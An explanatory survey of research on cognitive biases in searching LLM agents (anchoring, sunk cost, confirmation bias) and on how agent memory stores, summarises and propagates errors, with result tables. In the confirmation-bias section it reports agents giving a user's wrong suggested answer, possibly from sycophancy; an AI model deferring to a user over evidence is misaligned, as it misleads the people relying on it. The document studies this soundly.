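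Expertise seems to help people catch an agent's mistakes more than it helps them resist its leanings. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) watched 20 professionals use an agent on a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often stopped to check the agent's output. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's trial, neither research experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. An expert checking for errors won't find one in a choice between two defensible methods. KIberblick recommends that users write down their own inclination before they prompt the agent, then ask it for the best argument on the other side.

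## Searching for evidence over many steps

Like a model that answers from a fixed prompt, an agent that searches can misjudge the evidence it has, but it can also fail to find the evidence it needs. Suppose the outage agent suspects the payment service after reading the first alert. It searches for payment errors, gets results that are mostly about payments, and never sees the log showing that the database's machine ran out of memory. Its context now contains even more text about payments, so its next query is likely to be about payments too.

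Riddell and colleagues also tested Plan-and-Execute agents, in which the model plans the whole investigation from the opening alerts and adjusts the plan as results arrive. An early preference for one explanation can then shape every step of the first plan.

Reading the evidence fairly doesn't solve this problem. To correct a wrong first guess, an agent has to retrieve evidence against it, open that evidence and use it in the answer. If it manages each stage 90% of the time, it corrects itself in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of cases. If its guess skews the queries so that it retrieves the evidence only 30% of the time, the figure drops to 24%, even though the agent reads just as well as before. (These numbers are invented.)

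### A thousand small worlds

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 1,000 fictional worlds to find out where correction fails. They had ten models search these worlds and logged every query, search result, opened document and answer.

Each world is a collection of 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long, about invented people and events, so a model can't answer from memory. The program that wrote the documents also labelled which answer each one supports. The agent can run a keyword search, which returns the titles and nine-word snippets of up to three documents, or open a document in full. Each search or opening uses one call from a budget of 3, 8 or 12, depending on the experiment. A second model grades the final answer as correct, incorrect or no choice.

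### Which result comes first

In the anchoring experiment, a typical question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contains one document that names the right person, one that names the wrong person and one that names neither. Xiao and Yu ran each question twice, swapping the first two documents, and gave the agent three tool calls. They compared this with a passive condition where the prompt contained all the evidence in full and the agent had no tools.

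The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model gave the wrong name when the document supporting that name came first. The last column is the share of active runs in which the model declined to choose.

| Model | Active search | All evidence supplied | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
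| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. GLM-5's effect is small partly because it rarely named anyone.

If the advantage that causal masking gives to early text were the whole explanation, order should also have mattered when all the documents were in one prompt. It made a detectable difference there only in Qwen3-Next. But the two conditions differ in more than whether the agent searches:

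- The passive prompt contains full documents, while the active agent sees snippets and has to spend a call to open anything.
- The passive prompt contains three documents for the right name and two for the wrong one. An agent that spends its three calls on one search and two openings may read one document for each name, which leaves it with a tie.
- Xiao and Yu shuffled the remaining evidence separately for each passive prompt, so more than the first position changed.
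- The passive results come from earlier runs.

The tie makes it less clear that the effect is a bias. Search engines usually put better matches first, and the agent isn't told in the prompt that this one doesn't. An agent that has read one source for each name could reasonably use the ranking to decide between them.

Counting only wrong names may also hide an order effect in the passive condition. With the right document first, GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly in 141 of 200 passive runs, compared with 125 when the wrong one came first. GLM-5 went from 60 to 73. In nearly all the other runs, the models refused to choose, which doesn't count as a wrong name. These differences could be chance, but order may still matter when everything is supplied at once.

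The logs also show that models went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those 58 runs, but did so in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them. Making sure the agent opens both documents might therefore help Opus 5 but would do little for Sol. The comparison isn't controlled, because each agent chose what to open, and the snippets often revealed part of a name anyway.

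The size of the effect depends on interface details. Under earlier rules for counting calls and building the first page, Opus 5's effect was 7 points in one version and 36 in another. The estimates were positive for every model in every version, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

### Following a dead end

The sunk-cost experiment uses questions that take four steps to answer, such as which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. One chain of documents leads from the event to a delegation, then to its leader, who was the curator, and finally to the organisation she founded. Another chain starts with the organising committee and never reaches the answer.

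Xiao and Yu put ten invented steps of searching along the committee chain in the agent's context, written as if the agent had already taken them. They then gave it 12 calls of its own. They counted the agent as having switched strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

A long history could reduce switching just by filling the context. A neutral history therefore contains ten searches of about the same total length that have nothing to do with either chain. Let p₀ be the switching rate with no history, p_N the rate after the neutral history and p_D the rate after the dead end. Then

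p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket is the effect of having any long history, and the second is the additional effect of the dead end. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% after a neutral history and 23.5% after the dead end. Of the 76.5-point drop, 13 points came from the length of the history and 63.5 from the dead end. Two dead-end steps were enough to cause a large drop.

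No other model came close to Qwen's result. Seven showed drops of 3.6 to 17.4 points, all specific to the dead end, and MiniMax showed none. Xiao and Yu didn't run this comparison on Fable 5, whose safety filter blocks invented tool histories.

The second bracket measures more than a reluctance to abandon past work. Unlike the neutral history, the dead-end history contains names and leads that an agent might sensibly follow. It also ends with a request to continue the investigation "from where you left off", and an agent that took this literally would stay on the committee chain.

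One way to tell these explanations apart is to vary whose work the agent is told it is continuing. People often persist with a failing plan because they feel responsible for choosing it and want to justify the choice. If agents do the same, they should switch less often after their own work than after someone else's. Xiao and Yu gave the agent a summary of the same steps, described either as its own work or as notes from a previous assistant.

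No model showed a detectable difference in how often it switched after its own work and after someone else's. Qwen, the model most affected by dead ends, switched 8 points less after someone else's work, though this could be chance (p = .056 before correction for multiple tests). These results are hard to reconcile with a need to justify one's own decisions, which would lead to more switching after someone else's work. They fit better with an agent that follows whatever leads are in its context.

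The test may have had little room to show a difference for three of the other models, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Sol. Each showed zero difference, with the same interval that two groups would give if both switched every time. This suggests that these models nearly always switched, regardless of who had done the work.

Xiao and Yu also tried a version with no invented history, in which they rigged the agent's first five searches to favour the dead end. Many agents answered before making a sixth search, so this version provides little evidence about persistence. Only 12.5% of the Qwen runs reached a sixth search, and nearly all of those then switched.

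### Escalation without a search

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic business experiment on escalation of commitment for OpenAI's o4-mini in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. The model plays a financial executive who puts $10 million into one of two divisions, learns five years later how that division has done, and then divides another $20 million between them. People give the most money to a failing division when they chose it themselves.

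The model did the opposite, giving a failing division $4.65 million on average when the model itself had made the first investment and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. Successful divisions got about $14 million in both cases. When o4-mini was advising a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a failing division, it never supported the plan in 500 runs.

Two further experiments produced much more escalation, but their results are harder to interpret. When two copies of the model discussed the investment, the escalation rate was 46.2% if one was in charge and 99.2% if they were equals. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The table's averages for the share of money that went to consumer products, 0.462 for one group and 0.992 for the other, are the same as the escalation rates. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the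 table gives 0.487. Researchers should replicate the difference between the groups before anyone designs a team of agents around it.

In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. The model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division and mentioned a divorce and a child's tuition fees. These pressures would give a self-interested executive reason to support the division even without any past investment in it. The experiment had no control version without them, so it can't show that past investment caused the allocation.

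Other written scenarios have also failed to produce the effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B with several versions of a sunk-cost story and found a difference of exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and under two percentage points in the rest. Such a story states the past spending openly, and the model only has to recognise it as irrelevant. A search history is different because the agent has to work out for itself that a line of search is unproductive while its context is still full of leads for continuing it.

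### Checking a wrong suggestion

Xiao and Yu's third experiment tests confirmation bias. For example, a user asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one version, the user adds, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asks the agent to check. Corvane is the wrong answer. Three documents support her and three support the real author, but firsthand records from the time support only the real author. The agent has eight calls.

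The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy in six of the nine models with usable results. The table shows how often each agent retrieved and opened at least one document supporting the right answer, first without the suggestion and then with it. The next column shows how often an agent that had opened such a document gave the wrong name anyway.

| Model | Retrieved | Opened | Wrong name after opening | Accuracy lost (points) |
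|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% | none detected |

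Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence, and Qwen mostly failed to open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it about as often as before but used it less well. MiniMax opened it somewhat less often and was much more likely to give the wrong name after reading it. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 were as unaffected as Opus 5. Testing only final answers would make the other six models appear to have the same problem, although the fixes may be quite different.

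Luna's queries explain much of what happened. The wrong author's name appeared in 14% of them without a suggestion and in 79% with one. A keyword search for a name returns documents that contain it, and in these worlds most of those documents support that name. The search tool may therefore account for part of the result, and a tool that matched by meaning might return a more balanced set of documents.

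When the user suggested the right author instead, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. Since wrong suggestions lowered Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, suggestions help it on average only if the user is right more than about 59% of the time. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that trust in the user or sycophancy could explain the effect as well as confirmation bias. Asking the agent to state its own hypothesis before searching had small and inconsistent effects, though a model has little basis for a guess about a fictional book.

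### Instructions to look at the other side

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to look for evidence against its hypothesis. Xiao and Yu tried this on six models in the runs with the wrong suggestion. They also tried an instruction to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the agent opened counter-evidence and in its accuracy.

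| Model | Seek opposing evidence: opened | Accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The instruction to look for opposing evidence almost completely undid the damage in Sol. It also helped GLM-5, which had already been opening that evidence. Some of GLM-5's gain may come from committing to an answer more often, since it had declined to choose in 22% of the runs with the wrong suggestion. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence under this instruction but became less accurate, so a builder who checked only what it opened would have recorded an improvement. The instruction to read both sides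 probably helped Luna and Sol less because it covers only candidates the agent has already seen, and their main problem was failing to find the right one.

These tests were exploratory and used a single wording of each instruction. But Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) found a similar gap between making evidence available and getting a correct answer in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, which used real questions and about 100,000 documents. They recorded a wrong answer that a model had given without searching, put it back into the conversation and let the model search.

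Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of relevant documents retrieved by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5 (95% CI −5.0 to 6.0). Even when a page containing the answer came first in the results, the agents often did not open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt, rather than an irrelevant one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points in Qwen3.5 and 22.4 in Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia. This part of the study used only about 25 questions per model.

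Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of calls and gave no answer. A larger test used no search and always included passages with the right answer in the prompt. In that test, repeating the model's earlier error as a confident statement lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points. When a user insisted on the error and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss answers that changed from right to wrong were more often refusals to answer than repetitions of the error, so counting only repeated errors would miss much of the harm.

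### Guessing a hidden rule

Agents that do scientific work choose experiments as well as documents, and an early guess may also influence how they interpret the evidence. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) suggests that the agents it tested may have interpreted new data to fit their first hypothesis. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), the agent gave each hypothesis a starting probability and never overturned a hypothesis that started above 0.7. Confirmation bias could explain this, but the agent's confident guesses could also have been good.

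A game with a known answer avoids this ambiguity. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many people guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two, and kept testing triples that fitted it. They heard "yes" each time, so they became confident in the wrong rule.

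Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, built a version of the task for language models with a range of hidden rules. The model sees one triple that fits the rule. In each of 45 rounds, it then guesses the rule and proposes a triple to test. It learns whether each triple fits but not whether its guesses are right. In one example, the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even, and the first triple is 12, −36, −36. A model that guesses "the second and third numbers are equal" and tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6 gets two yeses and learns very little. Testing 2, 4, 6 would also get a yes, but that yes would refute the guess.

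The researchers measured confirmation bias as the number of incompatible tests (triples that violate the model's current guess) divided by the number of compatible ones:

I:C = total incompatible tests/total compatible tests

A ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones, and a lower ratio counts as more bias. The experiment covered eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, with thinking mode on and off. Without special instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Models with higher ratios found the rule more often.

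Two remedies came from research on people. Think-in-Opposites is an instruction to pick a feature of the earlier example and test a triple with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal is an instruction to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for the rest, called MED, so a "no" for DAX gives the model information about the MED rule.

In the paper's headline result, such instructions raised the average rate of discovery from 42% to 56% for the six models in thinking mode. Across all eleven models, the rate rose from about 32% to 39%. In the models without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised success by 6 points and Dual-Goal lowered it by 6.

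Turning on thinking mode in a Qwen3 model raised success but lowered the ratio, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of why models fail. Its introduction says that recent models with longer reasoning perform better and show less confirmation bias.

| Model | Rule found | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6% → 21% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23% → 34% | 0.72 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% → 41% | 0.50 → 0.14 |

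Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge in their results that reduced confirmation bias doesn't explain the gains from thinking. Better guesses might explain them, because a game counts as won if any of the 45 guesses is right. A model can therefore win by coming up with more plausible rules, even if it doesn't choose better tests.

In a further check, the researchers gave the models a list of possible rules. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio in Qwen3 14B, from 0.87 to 1.91, but success stayed at 79%. They attribute the lack of improvement to the easier task. It would also fit with much of the usual difficulty being in thinking of the right rule, since the models could now pick it from the list.

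### Training the habit in

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the improvement permanent. They recorded the tests that a model chose under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, then fine-tuned models to choose those tests without it. On new rules, Qwen3 32B's success rose from 41% to 64% after training on its own tests. The 8B model's success rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own tests, a gain just short of statistical significance, and to 59% after training on the 32B model's tests.

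They then tried the trained models on different tasks. In the Blicket test, which psychologists developed for children, the player puts objects on a machine to find out which of them turn it on and by what rule. The trained 32B model solved 77% of these puzzles, up from 57% before training, but the untrained model solved 86% when given the instruction. The 8B model didn't clearly improve.

In mathematics, the pattern was reversed. The researchers told models when an answer was wrong and let them retry up to five times. The 8B model trained on its own tests eventually solved 60% of the problems from AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, while the untrained version solved 33%. The 32B model's smaller gain could have been due to chance. Training on a number game can evidently help with other tasks, but a different model benefited on each task, so it isn't yet possible to predict where the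 training will help.

### When looking for support makes sense

Confirming tests work badly in Wason's game because of the rule he chose. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that a positive test, meaning one that fits the hypothesis, can still refute it. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two" and the rule is "increasing numbers", every positive test gets a yes, so only triples that violate the guess can expose the mistake. If the rule is instead "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad. The positive test 1, 3, 5 then gets a no, which refutes the guess, while triples that violate the guess always get a no and so can never refute it.

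What matters is which test is more likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out the same share, so that it is about the right size. Let z⁺ be the chance that a case the hypothesis picks out lacks the property, and z⁻ the chance that a case it leaves out has it. The hypothesis then has as many false alarms as misses, so pz⁺ = (1 − p)z⁻, which gives

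z⁺ = z⁻(1 − p)/p

When the property is rare, positive tests are much more likely than negative tests to refute the hypothesis. Suppose 20 of a shop's 1,000 machines are failing, and the agent suspects an update that 20 machines received. Of the updated machines, 12 are failing and 8 are not, and another 8 failing machines never had the update. Checking a random updated machine has an 8 in 20 chance (40%) of refuting the hypothesis, while checking a random machine without the update has an 8 in 980 chance (0.8%). An agent that checked only updated machines would have a poor I:C ratio even though its strategy was sensible.

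Jhaveri and colleagues reply to this objection that their hidden rules are generally broad, as Wason's was. That is only partly true of their test set. One group of rules includes both "at least one odd number", which fits seven triples in eight, and "all cube numbers", which fits fewer than one in 10,000. If the hidden rule is "all cube numbers" and the model guesses "at least one odd number", almost any positive test will refute the guess, yet that test counts as confirming in the ratio. The link between higher ratios and success suggests that incompatible tests were useful in these games overall, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether a particular test was a good choice.

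The human version of Dual-Goal is another reason for caution. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which people who heard "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no" solved Wason's problem much more often, although they ran even fewer tests than usual that violated their hypothesis. The participants treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests on both.

This changes what should count as confirmation bias in a search. When the outage agent suspects the payment service and opens its logs, it is running a good positive test, because it could learn from the logs that the service is only waiting for a database. Luna's searches for "Maren Corvane" were also positive tests, but much weaker ones, because a keyword search for either author's name brings up documents that support that author. The result therefore depends mostly on which name the user suggested. Searching for the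 book's title alone would give the agent a better chance of finding out that the user was wrong.

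## What the agent stores and recalls

An agent's context normally lasts for one task. If the outage agent traces a payment failure to a machine that ran out of memory, it won't have that finding in its next investigation unless the program has saved it in a memory store outside the model. Saved records can spare the agent a long search, but they can also carry its mistakes into later tasks. By contrast, the dead-end histories that Xiao and Yu planted affected only the task at hand.

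### The memory cycle

| Step | What happens | How a bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The program saves the request, the agent's steps and the result | A lenient check lets a wrong diagnosis into the store as if it were right |
| Summarise | A model condenses several records into a general lesson | "The database stalled because its machine ran out of memory" becomes "check the database first" |
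| Retrieve | The program ranks the records for a new task and copies the top few into the context | The ranking favours last week's outages over an older one that fits better |
| Reuse | The model works on the task with those records in view | The agent repeats an old diagnosis although the new logs contradict it |
| Delete | The program removes records to save space or improve quality | The only record of a rare fault disappears because nobody has needed it lately |

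The program then saves the new result too, so what the agent retrieves today affects what it can retrieve later. Not every system includes all five steps. The designs in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) include a store that never deletes or summarises anything and a short buffer that returns only the latest few items, whatever they contain.

### Ranking the records

Many systems rank records by a score from *Generative Agents* (2023), a project that used language models to simulate human behaviour in a sandbox game. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memories that work by retrieval still use it:

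score = a × recency + b × importance + c × relevance

Recency falls exponentially with the time since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a language model's rating of the record. Relevance measures how closely the record's meaning matches the current situation. The program rescales each quantity so that the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

Suppose payments are timing out again, and the store holds these two records among others. (The values are invented.)

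| Record | Relevance | Importance | Recency | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 3, 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks ago, a database machine ran out of memory and payments stalled | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Yesterday, an expired certificate blocked card payments | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

When all the weights are 1, which *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* gives as the original setting, yesterday's record scores higher even though it fits the problem less well. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) used weights of 3 for relevance, 2 for importance and 0.5 for recency for coding agents. With those weights, the older record scores much higher.

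The score also favours records that the agent already uses, because each retrieval resets the recency clock. Rescaling adds to this effect by giving the newest candidate a full point more for recency than the oldest, even if only an hour separates them.

Favouring recent records can be sensible, but the right recency weight depends on how fast the world changes. If there is a 2% chance each day that someone rebuilds the shop's system, the probability that a 30-day-old record still describes the current system is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the daily chance is 20%, the probability is about 0.1%.

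To show that an agent overweights recent records, an experimenter needs tasks with known answers. The experimenter lowers the weight on recency and measures the change in accuracy. If accuracy rises, the original weight was too high, and if it falls, recency was providing useful information. The same test works for the weight on similarity.

Testing the effect of memories that are irrelevant to the task requires a different control. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines cases such as a note that the user is careful with money at home, which might lead an agent to choose a worse setting for a tool at work. It compares agents with no memories, neutral memories or memories that reflect one such trait. It defines drift as the shift towards worse settings beyond what neutral memories cause.

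### Repeating the answer to a similar task

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) followed three agents through long sequences of tasks. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path over the next few seconds (2,000 tasks), and one identified attacks from network traffic (1,200 tasks). Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Before each task, the agent received one to four records of similar past tasks.

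The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It can be appropriate, since similar questions about hospital records usually need similar code. But if the stored output is wrong, the agent may copy the mistake, and the program may then save the copy.

To measure the damage from stored errors, researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Performance improved immediately, and the gap between the two versions then widened, both when the agent saved everything and when a language model decided what to save. The stored errors therefore caused the loss. But the records didn't mark which paths were wrong, so the result is clearer evidence of faulty records than of misplaced trust by the agent.

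The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right under four storage rules.

| What the program adds to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that pass a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

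Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, though only slightly worse for network attacks. The strict check did best on every task, but it stands in for a human reviewer who is always right. Relying on a language model's approval is more realistic. This nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, but the driving agent would have done better saving nothing.

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deletion. Deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the store by 60% to 85% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Another rule deleted records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. With the strict check, this rule raised accuracy to 42.7% on hospital records, 51.8% on driving and 67.7% on network attacks. With the language model as judge, it lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, so a poor judge can do harm both when it saves records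 and when it deletes them.

Applying both deletion rules with the strict check left the hospital agent with just 248 records and its best score, 42.9%. (The published formula would delete only records that fail both tests, but the small stores suggest that failing either was enough.)

The gains from removing records with poor results are some of the best evidence that agents can overweight similarity. The deleted hospital records had matched new tasks about as well as the others, but the agent's output on those tasks was not much like what the records contained. The deleted records were of little use, and accuracy rose after they were removed.

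### Errors that become lessons

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distinguish between reusing an error and reproducing it. Suppose the store contains a false rule, "restart the payment service first". An agent that retrieves the rule and follows it reuses the error. If payments happen to recover soon after the restart, a model that later summarises the investigation may write a new lesson, "restarting the payment service fixes timeouts". That reproduces the error, and deleting the original rule won't remove the new lesson.

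The direct evidence that harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, lessons were flagged more often if they came from investigations that had used a flagged lesson. But the agent may simply have retrieved both lessons on harder tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many lessons each comparison included.

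In a separate test on 30 tasks, the agent succeeded on 20% of tasks when given deliberately wrong lessons, compared with 23% with no lessons and 40% with correct ones. The difference between wrong lessons and none is about one task. The test covered only immediate use of the lessons, so it can't show whether errors pass into new ones.

Summaries can be wrong even when every record they are based on is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model turned the correct solutions into lessons. It still solved every puzzle when it summarised all the solutions together, but when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds.

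In a larger version, repeated ten times on 33 puzzles, the drop was smaller, from 58.5% to 38.5%. This is probably the better estimate, because the researchers picked the original 19 puzzles for a perfect score that may have been partly luck.

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model groups tasks that don't belong together, drops the conditions under which a lesson holds, or draws too narrow a lesson from near-identical cases. They also suggest that early lessons act as anchors for later rewrites.

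Newer models did not escape the problem. The table shows accuracy for agents with full control over their own memory.

| Model | No memory | Highest point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some drop from the peak score is expected because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores. A fairer comparison is with the score without memory. Compared with that, Sonnet 5 still gained from its memory, GLM 5.2 broke even and the other two did worse with memory.

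### Keeping the records, or training the writer

If summarising causes the damage, a program could save the original records without the lessons drawn from them. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose, the agents mostly kept raw records and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise. Agents with summaries switched off did equally well. Raw records accumulate, though, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of summary.

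Wang and colleagues propose a compromise called Anti-Persistence. The program keeps the raw records, and the model can write advice from them for the current task, but the program discards the advice afterwards. They tested it with three models on simulated household, online shopping and elementary science tasks. Average success was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for raw records alone, 49.0% for stored lessons alone and 49.3% for both together.

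In a more direct comparison, agents wrote advice the same way in both conditions, and the program either saved or discarded it. Discarding it raised Llama 4 Scout's success on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 92.7% to 96.0%. This is good evidence against saving such advice by default, but it doesn't show whether the harm came from reuse or reproduction, because saved advice allows both.

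Screening the lessons gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson in the shopping tasks, the success rate with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Another option is to train the model that writes the memory. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, worked with agents that rewrite a running summary after every step. They added one of four extra goals to the training of a small Llama model:

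- predicting a reward linked to progress on the task
- predicting what comes next
- matching the meaning of a reference summary
- reacting less to changes in the previous summary

Of the four goals, predicting the reward worked best. On science tasks that the model hadn't seen in training, it raised the average score from 45.2 to 49.0. After further reinforcement learning, the score was 50.5, compared with 42.1 for the ordinary version. On household tasks, it raised the success rate from 92.5% to 95.5% before the reinforcement learning, or four more successes in 134. Matching a reference summary lowered the scores, and combining all four goals worked less well than predicting the reward alone.

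These scores don't show that the trained summaries contained fewer errors. The same model also chose the agent's actions, so the training may have improved those instead. Choi and colleagues examined errors directly in only one run, by an agent without the extra training. Its summary placed it in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot, and the wrong room later reappeared. The agent gave the old summary too much weight, since its own observations contradicted it, but one run can't show how often this happens.

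### An evaluator's preferences

A memory store can also pass on the biases of the evaluator that chose what to save. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), an agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers picked one to save. A second agent then answered new questions using either this store or one whose answers were picked by a neutral evaluator. Liu measured the distance between the scores of the two sets of answers, with zero meaning no difference.

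The distance was 13.18 (95% CI 9.05 to 21.10) for an older DeepSeek model, V4-Chat. It fell to 2.03 when a model summarised the records first, perhaps because summarising shortens them. The distance was exactly zero for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu ran the Claude test only once. A preference for answers that cite authorities had no effect in any of 15 controlled runs. The figure of 11.45 for that preference in the paper's abstract comes from a single run that Liu could not replicate.

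The zeros are hard to interpret. Two sets of newly written answers would rarely get identical scores unless the two stores were almost the same. In some of the authority runs, Liu found that the evaluator had scored all candidate answers about equally, so there may have been no bias to pass on. Even the length preference had only a weak effect on the store, where saved answers averaged 298 words instead of 290.

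Copying the length of past answers is not clearly a mistake either. An agent given five long answers as examples has some reason to think its users want long answers. The test would be stronger if the prompt asked for a different length and the agent still followed the examples.

### When past work widens or narrows the search

Seeing earlier work can also affect how many options an agent considers. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) gave ten software design tasks to teams of five agents running Claude Sonnet 4. Some teams also received material from an earlier team, such as a transcript of its discussion, its finished code or a list of the options it had rejected. Another copy of the model then judged what share of the known design trade-offs each team had discussed.

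One task was to design a rate limiter, which restricts how often users can send requests. Without extra material, the teams immediately chose the standard solution and discussed 3% of the trade-offs. A transcript raised this to 59%, and a list of rejected options raised it to 70%. Even an unrelated technical document raised it to 39%. On another task, which involved a program for managing software on a cluster of machines, a transcript lowered the share from 47.5% to 25.6%.

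Vigraham explains both results by anchoring. If the model already has a default solution, earlier work gives it an alternative and broadens the discussion, but if the model would have explored anyway, earlier work gives it something to settle on. Consistent with this, on tasks that teams had discussed more without help, the largest gain from any material was smaller (r = −0.82).

That correlation depends heavily on the rate-limiter task. Without that task, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.23. The task also accounts for six of the seven significant improvements. The evidence for narrowing is broader, with 11 significant declines across seven of the other nine tasks. Finished code and transcripts caused most of those declines.

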